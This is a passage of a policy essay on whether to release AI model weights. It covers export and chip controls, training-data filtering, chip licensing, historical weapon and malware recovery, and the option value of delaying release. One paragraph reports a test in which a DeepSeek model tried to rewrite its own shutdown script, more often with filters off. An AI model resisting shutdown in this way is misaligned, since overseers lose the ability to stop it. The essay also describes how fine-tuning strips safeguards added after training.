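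The proposal could therefore greatly affect the next large model without affecting the last one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing can already stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He describes the government as undecided about how to balance openness against security. An opinion article in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the October draft as a sign that Beijing wants everyone to know it could end the releases.

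If a licensing office closes but the law stays in force, companies that obey the law have to stop exporting because nobody can give them permission, while smugglers continue as before. If the police and courts also stop working, many law-abiding companies would probably start exporting again.

### Chips as a chokepoint

Khawam makes the more promising argument for export controls, which is that they can still work at a few points in the supply chain. FDD (2025), a US think tank, identifies these points as chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. It argues that controls there delay and degrade China's ability to train and use frontier AI, and give the United States time to move ahead.

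Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers can compensate for scarce chips with more efficient algorithms and better model designs. Its example is DeepSeek, which built highly competitive open-weight models despite the controls. But Chatham House accepts evidence that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. The two positions are compatible if controls slow a rival without stopping it. A third Just Security article reaches roughly that conclusion, saying that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when people around the world can adapt open-weight models.

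Chip controls do most to delay the training of new frontier models and least to stop people from running small models that are already public. A chip shortage can delay frontier training by months or years, but even Kimi K3 runs on few enough accelerators that a determined buyer could smuggle or rent them.

Renting chips is a gap in export controls, because a customer can use a chip without importing it. The US Commerce Department has begun to address this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule from November 2026 that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. To enforce the rule, officials must review sales and find out who really controls each data centre.

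If enforcement of chip controls stopped, countries that had been short of chips would still be short at first, then buy more as suppliers filled their orders. The controls would therefore still have an effect for some months after enforcement ended, but a lapsed control on model weights could become worthless in the time it takes to send a file.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing that material from the training text. A user who removes the model's safeguards then has no hidden knowledge to recover. Every copy of the model has the same control, and nobody has to enforce it later.

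O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and others on filtered versions. A keyword search flagged every document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8–9% of the total. In another, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless, so only about 5% of that stage's documents were removed.

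The checking used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says dozens of examples can undo such added safeguards within minutes.

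The result is encouraging but comes from small models. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to prevent. A model that resists retraining also isn't necessarily expensive to retrain. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, processing 300 million tokens with a model of this size takes about nine hours on one H100, which costs about $17. The main obstacles are probably finding enough accurate text and knowing what to do with it.

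Other experiments have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, perhaps because of how the developers applied it. Nobody yet knows how well filtering works where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily, as in hacking and cyber defence. A developer may also discover a faulty filter only after months of training and then have to start again.

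In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In their largest models, this reduced medical ability about as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000 would. Filtering became more effective with size, which eases the worry that larger models would learn the filtered subject from what little remains in the data. But these models were far smaller than the frontier models that cause most concern.

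The strongest objection to filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

Filtering still makes misuse harder for a novice, who may not know which documents to look for or whether they are correct. It would hinder an expert who already has a good library much less. If institutions failed so badly that the internet stopped working, users could give the model only documents they had saved, and filtering might become somewhat more effective. But they might also have saved an older, unfiltered model. Filtering one model reduces the overall risk only while no unfiltered model of similar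 ability is available.

Filtering depends on institutions before release. If regulators or customers stopped asking for it, developers might skip it in their next models to save effort, but filtered models already in circulation would be no more dangerous than before.

### Chips that need authorisation

Offline licensing would make AI chips work only with regular permission from an outside body. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that let a chip do a fixed amount of work. When a licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner gets another. Unlike an export control, licensing could affect a chip after its sale, and it would apply to any program the chip runs, including a downloaded open-weight model.

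Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, presents a simple design that manufacturers might add through an update to the chip's built-in software:

1. The chip's owner asks the regulator for a licence, by email if the chip has no internet connection.
2. The regulator issues a small file that names the chip and the number of clock cycles it may run for, and signs the file with a secret digital key.
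3. The chip checks the signature, records that it has used the licence and starts counting down.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets a new licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. If the regulator closed and nobody replaced it, every chip on such a licence would stop after about a week of continuous use, whether it belonged to a terrorist, a hospital or a company repairing software. The chip can't detect whether a new licence is missing because the regulator refused it or because the regulator no longer exists.

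The launch codes for the warheads in Ukraine were a similar lock, but a code needs to work only once, while a chip licence would need renewing for as long as the chip lasted. Power cuts would make renewals more frequent, because a chip in Petrie's design loses the rest of its licence whenever it is switched off. A week's licence might last only a day in a country with daily blackouts.

Regulators could issue longer licences to give lawful users more time to cope with a failure. They might have to anyway, because each used licence must be recorded in permanent memory, and a chip may have room for only tens or hundreds of records. With room for 100, weekly licences would fill the memory in less than two years, and a chip meant to last five years would need licences of about 18 days each. But a year-long licence would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for up to a year. Owners could also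 stockpile licences, which would keep a hospital running after the regulator failed but would let a dangerous user ignore an order to stop. Petrie suggests that regulators prevent stockpiling by demanding proof that old licences have been used.

If unlicensed chips were slowed rather than stopped, a hospital could keep some of its services, but an attacker willing to wait could also keep working. If the licensing system covered only data-centre accelerators, many users would be outside it. The regulator's failure could then stop the large computers that defenders rely on while small groups kept using gaming GPUs.

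Over several years, owners might instead find a way around the lock. They would have time to look for flaws, and nobody could fix those flaws if the manufacturer had also closed. Petrie thinks physical attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but someone who wanted to run a small model would need to unlock only one.

### Who could seize the licensing power

Anyone who stole the regulator's key could make valid licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them. Suppose there are three regulators, and each independently has a 10% chance that it will stop working during some period.

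| Signatures required | Chance that chips stop | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| The only regulator's | 10% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2 |
| All three | 27.1% | 3 |

Requiring two of three regulators protects against both a failure and a theft. Requiring all three makes theft hardest but nearly triples the risk of an accidental shutdown compared with a single regulator. These figures assume that the regulators fail independently, which is optimistic. Three regulators in allied countries might all stop working in the same war, and a government that dominated the alliance might be able to direct two of them.

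The chip manufacturer would have comparable power. It uses its own key to approve changes to the chip's software, so a corrupt employee or someone who stole the key could remove the licence check. Petrie thinks manufacturers shouldn't decide who gets licences, because of their commercial interests, but they would still control the software that enforces those decisions.

A government could take control of chip licensing without stealing anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a way for governments or international bodies to halt AI development even after the chips are in use. It suggests refusing licences for chips that have moved to a prohibited country or become linked to a disallowed person or organisation. A government that had just won a coup could classify its opponents' newspapers and universities as disallowed organisations. It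 could also refuse licences to foreign chip owners during a trade dispute.

The Fable 5 order shows how little explanation a government might give. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Courts could enforce such limits on a chip regulator as long as they remained independent. Giving rival governments a share of the keys might offer more lasting protection, though lawful users could lose their chips whenever those governments refused to cooperate.

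## What has been recovered or made harmless after control was lost

After weapons or software escape control, governments and companies can try to recover them, make them harder to use, or protect their likely targets. The best evidence on recovery comes from guns and missiles. The best evidence on the other two approaches comes from leaked and pirated software, which people can copy as easily as model weights.

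### Collecting guns in Albania

Looters emptied Albania's arsenals in 1997, during riots over the collapse of pyramid schemes. The Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* reports that 549,775 weapons were lost and that the authorities had collected nearly 223,000 guns, or about 41%, by 2005. *Ready or Not* (Hvidemose, Istrefi et al., 2009) gives slightly lower figures of 524,226 looted and 201,365 collected, or about 38%.

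Many of the other guns had left the country. *'You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door'* (Faltas and Paes, 2003) reports that traffickers sent a considerable part of them to ethnic Albanians in Kosovo during the 1999 crisis.

Albania's president asked the UN for help in February 1998, according to the United Nations (1999). The government wanted to buy the guns back. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) instead offered public works, such as roads and schools, to communities that handed guns in. Cash would have rewarded individual looters, who might have spent it on other weapons.

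The first programme, in the district of Gramsh, collected about 6,000 weapons at a cost of $207 each, and the second cost $557 per weapon. These costs are high partly because the money also paid for the public works.

UNDP couldn't afford projects for every community in its third programme, in 2002, so it made them compete. Each community's score was

weapons handed in × weapons handed in ÷ number of families.

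A village of 100 families with 20 guns would score 4, while a town of 1,000 families with 60 guns would score 3.6. The formula therefore gave small places a chance against larger ones, though many participants didn't know about it.

Faltas and Paes doubt that the rewards were the main reason people gave up their guns. A poor farmer who needed a gun for protection, or could sell it for $250, would not hand it over for a village school. They think the approach works only where owners don't need their guns, can't get a good price for them and regard them partly as common property. The police collected similar amounts in the seven prefectures where UNDP offered no rewards and the five where it did. Faltas and Paes suggest that publicity from the programme had spread across the country.

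Fear of prosecution is another likely reason, since it applied everywhere. An amnesty for people who surrendered weapons was due to end on 4 August 2002. In the last five weeks before the deadline, UNDP's programme collected 31% more weapons than in the previous three months combined.

A new government took office at the end of July and made no noticeable effort to carry out the threat to prosecute gun owners. It soon dismantled the collection organisation, in which about 250 officials had worked. In March 2003 parliament passed another amnesty, which UNDP staff had drafted to keep their programme going. Faltas and Paes think the amnesty was a mistake because it taught owners that they could keep their guns without punishment.

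The number of guns collected also overstates the gain in safety. Faltas and Paes suspect that up to half the weapons in the third programme were largely irrelevant to security, because they were broken, could fire only blanks or were museum pieces. People surrendered hardly any pistols, which are especially useful for crime. An amnesty in 2017 brought in only about 1,600 guns, and in 2021 police found 18 sites in Tirana where people were storing and modifying military weapons. According to the Global Initiative, most organised-crime killings in Albania since 1997 are believed to have involved looted guns, but its source is an interview with a journalist and there are no official statistics.

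Even this partial recovery needed a working police force, an amnesty law and foreign help. A minister told the UK Parliament (2000) that the EU had pledged 500,000 euros. Britain also sent two ammunition specialists, who were badly needed because people in Gramsh were at first throwing boxes of ammunition out of third-floor windows and sending children to the collection sites with unexploded munitions. According to UNDP, the EU is still paying for small-arms control in the region under a 2025 decision.

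### Securing missiles in Libya

The United States began looking for Libya's shoulder-fired missiles before the war there ended. After the fighting turned in the rebels' favour in August 2011, the State Department sent an expert to Benghazi to agree a programme with the rebels' Transitional National Council, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. Libyan teams and foreign specialists then searched the country for missiles to secure or disable.

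A US effort in Libya secured or otherwise accounted for roughly 5,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and components. Andrew Shapiro, the State Department official in charge, called it the most extensive effort of its kind in US history, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Hunt for MANPADS in Libya*. The share of missiles recovered can't be reliably calculated, because the total includes parts and nobody knows how many missiles Libya had when the war began. A later British estimate of the number still missing in 2013 ranged from 3,000 to 12,000.

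The programme needed American money and specialists, as well as Libyans who could let the teams into the depots. Getting that access became harder as armed groups took over more of the country. The Small Arms Survey cites UN investigators who wrote in early 2014 that groups with weak or no links to the state still held thousands of missiles. Later that year the Islamist group Ansar al-Sharia captured a base in Benghazi and posted pictures of missile launch tubes it had found there. GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, says continuing violence has made it extremely difficult to manage ammunition in Libya.

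Albania had a state again within a couple of years and could keep collecting guns for decades. In Libya, enough of the country was open to the recovery teams for perhaps only two or three years.

### EternalBlue and the computers nobody patched

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and developed an exploit called EternalBlue to take advantage of it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April 2017, along with other material stolen from the agency. Microsoft had already released a patch in March, according to the security company Pindrop.

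On 12 May, attackers used the EternalBlue exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In late June, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread using the same exploit (Kopriva, *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, 2022).

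England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of WannaCry's best-documented victims. The attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, while the other 46 were disrupted mainly because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. The NHS probably cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

The NHS's technology agency sent NHS organisations alerts in March and April telling them to install the patch, but it had no power to make them do so. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old equipment was not the main problem.

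The number of vulnerable computers later fell by 94% over five years. Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, found 91,081 a month after WannaCry, according to its *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*. Later Shodan searches found 6,844 in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Parting Shots* (2020), and 5,565 in July 2022, according to Kopriva.

The number fell by about 60% a year until 2020 and by only about 9% a year after that. The remaining owners may not know about the flaw, or may have equipment they can't easily update.

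These counts include some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, though Kopriva thinks thousands of real machines would be left even if half were decoys. The counts also leave out computers inside private networks, which Shodan can't scan but where WannaCry and NotPetya could spread from one machine to the next. And some of the decline must be due to people throwing away old computers.

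Nobody recalled EternalBlue, and copies of it still work on unpatched machines, but attackers can now reach far fewer of those machines. Patching therefore achieved more than any recall could have, although it came too late for the victims of the 2017 attacks.

### Unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security staff use to find weaknesses in their own network by simulating an attack. Criminals used pirated copies of older versions for real attacks. According to Microsoft, one group used such a copy against Ireland's health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its IT system.

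In 2023 Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and an organisation that shares security information among health companies started a campaign against these copies. They obtained a court order to seize internet domains linked to the criminals, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). They also asked hosting companies to take down servers running the program. In July 2024 police forces from several countries joined in. They reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of these, or 86%, went offline.

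Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* says the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80% in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* repeats the figure but attributes it to Fortra, which has a commercial interest in the campaign's success. Fortra doesn't explain how it counted. "In the wild" normally means in visible use, so the figure doesn't measure how many copies criminals have saved on their own disks.

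Faster takedowns could also explain part of the decline. Fortra says a server now stays up for less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week. Cutting each server's life from five weeks to one would reduce the number online at any time from about 500 to about 100, an 80% fall, even if criminals kept setting up as many as before.

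Even then, the campaign would have helped, because criminals would have less time to use each server and would have to keep replacing them. But some may have switched to other tools, in which case attacks fell by less than 80%. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* acknowledged at the start that the work would need persistence. In the example, if the takedowns stopped and servers again lasted five weeks, all 500 would be back online within five weeks.

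### What could work for AI models

Attempts to take back a published model are unlikely to succeed, as the failed withdrawals of WizardLM-2 and other models have shown. Albania recovered 41% of its looted guns, but deleting the same share of a model's copies would leave the model about as easy to get as before.

Making a model harder to use is more realistic when people offer it as a service to the public. A website that runs an altered image model for paying customers has a domain, servers and payment accounts, and courts and companies can act against all of them. Somebody who runs the same model on a gaming GPU at home needs none of these. Investigators can look for the servers that criminals using Cobalt Strike need to communicate with victims' computers, but private use of a model often needs no such server.

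Protecting targets works however many copies exist, but it suits some kinds of harm much better than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a steep rise in misuse of AI, particularly for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Sexual deepfakes, for example, exploit no flaw that anyone could fix, so shutting down services and punishing users may be the best options left.

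Even in cybersecurity, a model is harder to defend against than EternalBlue was. EternalBlue used particular flaws in Windows that Microsoft fixed in one security update, but a capable model can look for new flaws in many programs. The *Singapore Consensus* says that AI has increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

### Building defences before a capability spreads

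Several researchers argue that society can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, so it should prepare for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This can mean making harmful use less likely, defending against it or repairing the damage afterwards.

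In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the fact that the best models cost more and more to train, while the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A government can track who leads in AI by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to guard against a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people each year as the necessary computers become cheaper. Toner concludes that permanent restrictions would become both more intrusive and less effective.

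Toner instead proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner supports limited delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do would also help, since defenders could start earlier.

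On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish their methods, and Ma (2026) says in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are also restricting access to cryptographic research. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

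This is close to what Toner recommends, but nobody knows how long the buffer will last. The joint statement points out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Two of the world's leading AI companies can probably replace their cryptography in about six months, but a small hospital may need much longer. New cryptography also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and may be able to read later.

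EternalBlue gives another reason to doubt that a short buffer is enough. At least 91,081 machines were still vulnerable three months after the patch came out and one month after WannaCry made headlines worldwide. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which is often enough time to write a patch but not to get everyone to install it.

Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Özcan and colleagues say that societies still have a "narrow window" to prepare while threats are comparatively limited, but they want preparation to reinforce controls on AI, not replace them. This seems right, since controls can provide the time that preparation needs, and that time is of little use if nobody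 prepares.

### When the defenders are failing too

The argument for adaptation assumes that somebody can carry it out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who favour this approach, acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments would have to pass laws, provide money, coordinate many agencies and warn organisations quickly about new threats. They add that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. *Small models, big threats* (2026) likewise warns that resilience cannot grow until somebody builds and funds the infrastructure for it.

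The NHS struggled to respond to the WannaCry attack in 2017 under much easier conditions than these. Britain had a stable government, a free patch was available, and warnings had gone out weeks in advance. The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. During the attack, nobody was sure who was in charge, and staff whose email was down used WhatsApp on their own phones.

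The NHS recovered quickly partly because most of it was still working. WannaCry locked 25 acute hospital trusts out of devices, but 20 of them kept treating emergency patients throughout the weekend. The other five sent some patients to hospitals elsewhere, which would have been impossible if all the hospitals in a region had failed together. An independent researcher also found a kill switch on the first evening, which stopped the program from locking more machines.

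How much protection survives an institution's failure depends on whether somebody has to keep providing it.

| Defence | What happens if the people responsible stop work |
|---|---|
| A patch already installed | It keeps working until someone reinstalls the old software |
| New cryptography already in use | It keeps working unless someone finds a new weakness |
| Vaccines already given | They protect people until immunity fades |
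| Stockpiles of protective equipment | They last until they expire, but someone has to hand them out |
| Screening of DNA orders | It ends when suppliers stop checking |
| Monitoring for disease outbreaks | It ends almost at once |
| Takedowns of criminal servers | New servers build up within weeks |

The defences that last longest protect mainly against known threats. A patched computer is safe from EternalBlue even if Microsoft closes, but not from a flaw that a model finds a year later. People need working software companies, laboratories and hospitals to deal with new threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes institutions' capacity to respond to new threats in its definition of resilience, so by that definition some resilience is lost when institutions fail.

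Restrictions on access would not do better in the same crisis, since they also need officials, courts and police. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such restrictions are more fragile because they depend on a single chokepoint, and that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat them. Defences spread over thousands of organisations are unlikely to fail at once unless the cause is as broad as a long power cut. But they fail first where institutions are already poor. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended today.

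A government that expects to weaken, or whose neighbours might, could reduce this problem by concentrating on defences that keep working without attention. For example, it could replace old cryptography and vaccinate people while it still has the staff. It would still have no good substitute for the doctors who treat victims or the police who investigate attacks.

Tse and colleagues identify four factors that determine how risky an open-weight model is: its capabilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which they use it, and society's resilience. A model can therefore become riskier after its release even if nobody improves it. A model that was safe enough to publish while hospitals and software companies were working could become dangerous when they fail.

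## Deciding whether to release weights that cannot be recalled

A developer that keeps a model's weights private this year can still publish them next year, but once it publishes them, neither the developer nor any later government can undo the choice. Keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists have a way to estimate.

### Why waiting can be worth something

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it is intact. Claude Henry published a similar analysis of irreversible investments that year. All three found that people who decide based only on today's average expectations will go ahead too readily.

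Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. People who wait to build on an area can still build if it turns out to be ordinary or preserve it if it turns out to be precious, whereas people who have already built learn this too late to preserve it. Option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average results should take it into account.

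Waiting has this value only if the information arrives in time and people can get it without taking the irreversible step. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because outside researchers may find some of a model's flaws only after they have its weights. If a developer delays release for a year and nobody tests the model in that time, the developer learns nothing from the delay.

### A worked example

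Suppose publishing a safe model is worth 10, in arbitrary units, and a year's delay reduces that to 8. There is a 0.1 chance that the model would cause serious harm, with a net loss of 60. Publishing now then has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

If a year of testing reveals whether the model is harmful, the developer can publish it only if it is safe. Waiting yields

0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

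If weights could be recalled, the developer could publish at once and withdraw a harmful model after a first-year loss of 5. That would yield

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

A recallable release would be best, but weights can't be recalled, so the developer has to choose between publishing now, with an expected value of 3, and waiting a year to test, with an expected value of 7.2. A developer that asked only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm would publish now, because 3 is above zero, and would give up 4.2. Most of the value of waiting comes from the testing. If the year revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, waiting would be worth only 1.2.

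The example assumes that the tests are perfect, that nobody else publishes a similar model during the year, and that the developer counts harm to everyone. A real company gets part of the benefit of a release, in reputation or sales, but bears little of the harm to strangers, so publishing may be in its interest even when it is not in society's.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows where publishing now becomes the better choice.

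| Assumption | Value in the example | Publishing now is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm | 10% | Below about 3% |
| Loss from serious harm | 60 | Below 18 |
| Cost of a year's delay | 2 | Above about 6.7 |
| Share of harmful models that tests catch | 100% | Below 30% |

The tests therefore don't have to be very good. If they catch half of the harmful models and never reject a safe one, waiting yields 4.2, which is still better than 3.

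The loss from delay is harder to judge. In the example, waiting a year is better as long as it destroys less than two-thirds of the model's value. The loss could be that large in AI, where newer models soon overtake old ones. Waiting two or three months would lose much less of that value and might still leave enough time for the most important tests.

### If somebody else publishes first

Waiting prevents harm only if nobody else releases an equally harmful model in the meantime. Let r be the probability that somebody does, and assume that the two models are either both harmful or both safe. Waiting then yields

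7.2 − 6r.

Waiting is better than publishing immediately only when r is below 0.7. If the tests catch only half of harmful models, that threshold falls to 0.4, because waiting then prevents less harm.

Supporters of open release often argue that r is close to 1. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes their slogan that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Kimi K3 is some evidence for their view. It approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

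But r depends on what governments and other developers decide. Webster reports that in one July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent recently said they will reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models, partly because of the risks of publishing weights. If other developers did the same, an equally harmful model would be less likely to appear.

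If the current lag between open and closed models holds, an open model will probably match today's best closed model in less than a year. Withholding the closed model's weights would therefore give defenders only that long to prepare.

Developers can also make r high by expecting it to be high. Suppose two developers have equally risky models and each faces the payoffs above. If one expects the other to publish now, it gets 3 by publishing and only 1.2 by waiting, so it publishes. If it expects the other to wait, it gets 7.2 by waiting. Both might therefore publish, even though each would do better if both waited.

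A rule that bound both developers would solve this problem, but a voluntary promise by one of them might not. In a statement of 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory safety tests and writes that they would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

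### Marginal risk and a series of small steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In the example, publishing a model adds an expected loss of 6(1 − r). If an equally harmful model is already public, r is 1 and the release adds no expected loss.

This is a sensible way to judge the effect of one release. OpenAI relied on it in its worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models from the American company. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained the models further to find out how dangerous they could become. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

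Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers ignore any increase of less than 2 percentage points in the chance of serious harm, and ten successive releases each add 1.5 points. Every release passes, but together they raise the chance by 15 points. If the harm would cause a loss of 60, they add 9 to the expected loss.

The benefits of the releases add up too, so the total harm alone doesn't prove that the releases were a mistake. Each release in this series has an expected harm of 0.9, so all ten would be worthwhile if each brought a benefit of 1. The 2-point rule is flawed because it doesn't weigh harm against benefit. Ten releases that each brought a benefit of only 0.1 would also pass.

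Small increases are also hard to measure. A trial with 20 novices, like Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, could miss every increase in a steady rise. And equal gains on a test may not be equally dangerous. A model that can do nine of the ten stages of an attack may be of little use to a novice, while a slightly better one that can do all ten may be enough for the novice to carry it out.

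One remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the models that were public three years ago, as well as with the latest release. Another is to set an absolute limit on capability, which doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model. Thinking Machines Lab considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing harmful capabilities easier to use, for instance because people can customise it.

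### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer starts with access it can withdraw and widens it as evidence accumulates. This captures part of the value of a release that can be recalled. Suppose the developer in the example offers hosted access for a year before publishing the weights. If hosting cuts the cost of the delay from 2 to 0.5, and a harmful model causes a loss of 5 before the operator stops it, the expected value is

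0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.05.

Hosting the model for a year before deciding whether to release the weights is better than keeping it private for that year, and almost as good as a release that could be recalled. But this is true only if the year of hosting shows what effects the weights would have once they were public.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes stages of access, such as monitored use through its servers, customisation of the model on those servers, and use by vetted defenders. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. The company also has to move through the stages quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

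Hosted access also has a more basic limitation as a test, because it shows what people do with a model while the operator's filters are on, and downloaded weights do not come with those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them. A developer that had looked only at the hosted version would have greatly underestimated how often the model does this without filters.

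A developer therefore needs to run separate tests without the filters before it publishes the weights. The earlier stages of a staged release can better inform the final decision, but publishing the weights is just as irreversible at the end as at the beginning.

### What open copies protect

The case for publishing weights includes benefits that appear mainly when institutions fail. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), an industry letter that Google and OpenAI also signed, opposes broad restrictions on open models. It argues that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure. Attackers can breach a closed model, and its operator can make mistakes that outsiders cannot detect.

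During the shutdown of Fable 5, anyone with a suitable open-weight model on their own machines could have kept working. If a hosted service has a 5% chance of a long interruption each year, it has about a 40% chance of at least one in ten years, so a hospital that depends on the service has good reason to keep a backup.

Open copies also limit how a government can use its control over AI. A government that could order every operator to cut off opposition newspapers would find it harder to disable models the newspapers had already downloaded. It could still seize the newspapers' computers, but would have to find them one by one.

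The signatories argue that open models also help defenders, because people protecting computer systems need models comparable to those attackers use, and many teams working with open models will find and fix more vulnerabilities. This is plausible where a team can test its own software and install the repairs itself. Open models would also let such a team keep working if its usual AI supplier closed.

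However, most of this protection comes from having an adequate open model, not necessarily the newest. A hospital that already has Kimi K3 and the machines to run it gains little extra protection from another model of similar ability. A developer that counts only the marginal risk of a release should therefore count only its marginal benefit too. The main exception is defenders facing attackers with newer models, because an older model may miss flaws the attackers can find.

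A developer could also give private copies of the model to selected hospitals, power companies and software maintainers without publishing the weights. The copies would keep working if the developer closed, and fewer attackers would have the model than if the weights were public. But every private copy is another chance for the weights to leak, and somebody has to choose who gets one. Small organisations and the government's opponents might well be left out.

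### What attackers and later governments inherit

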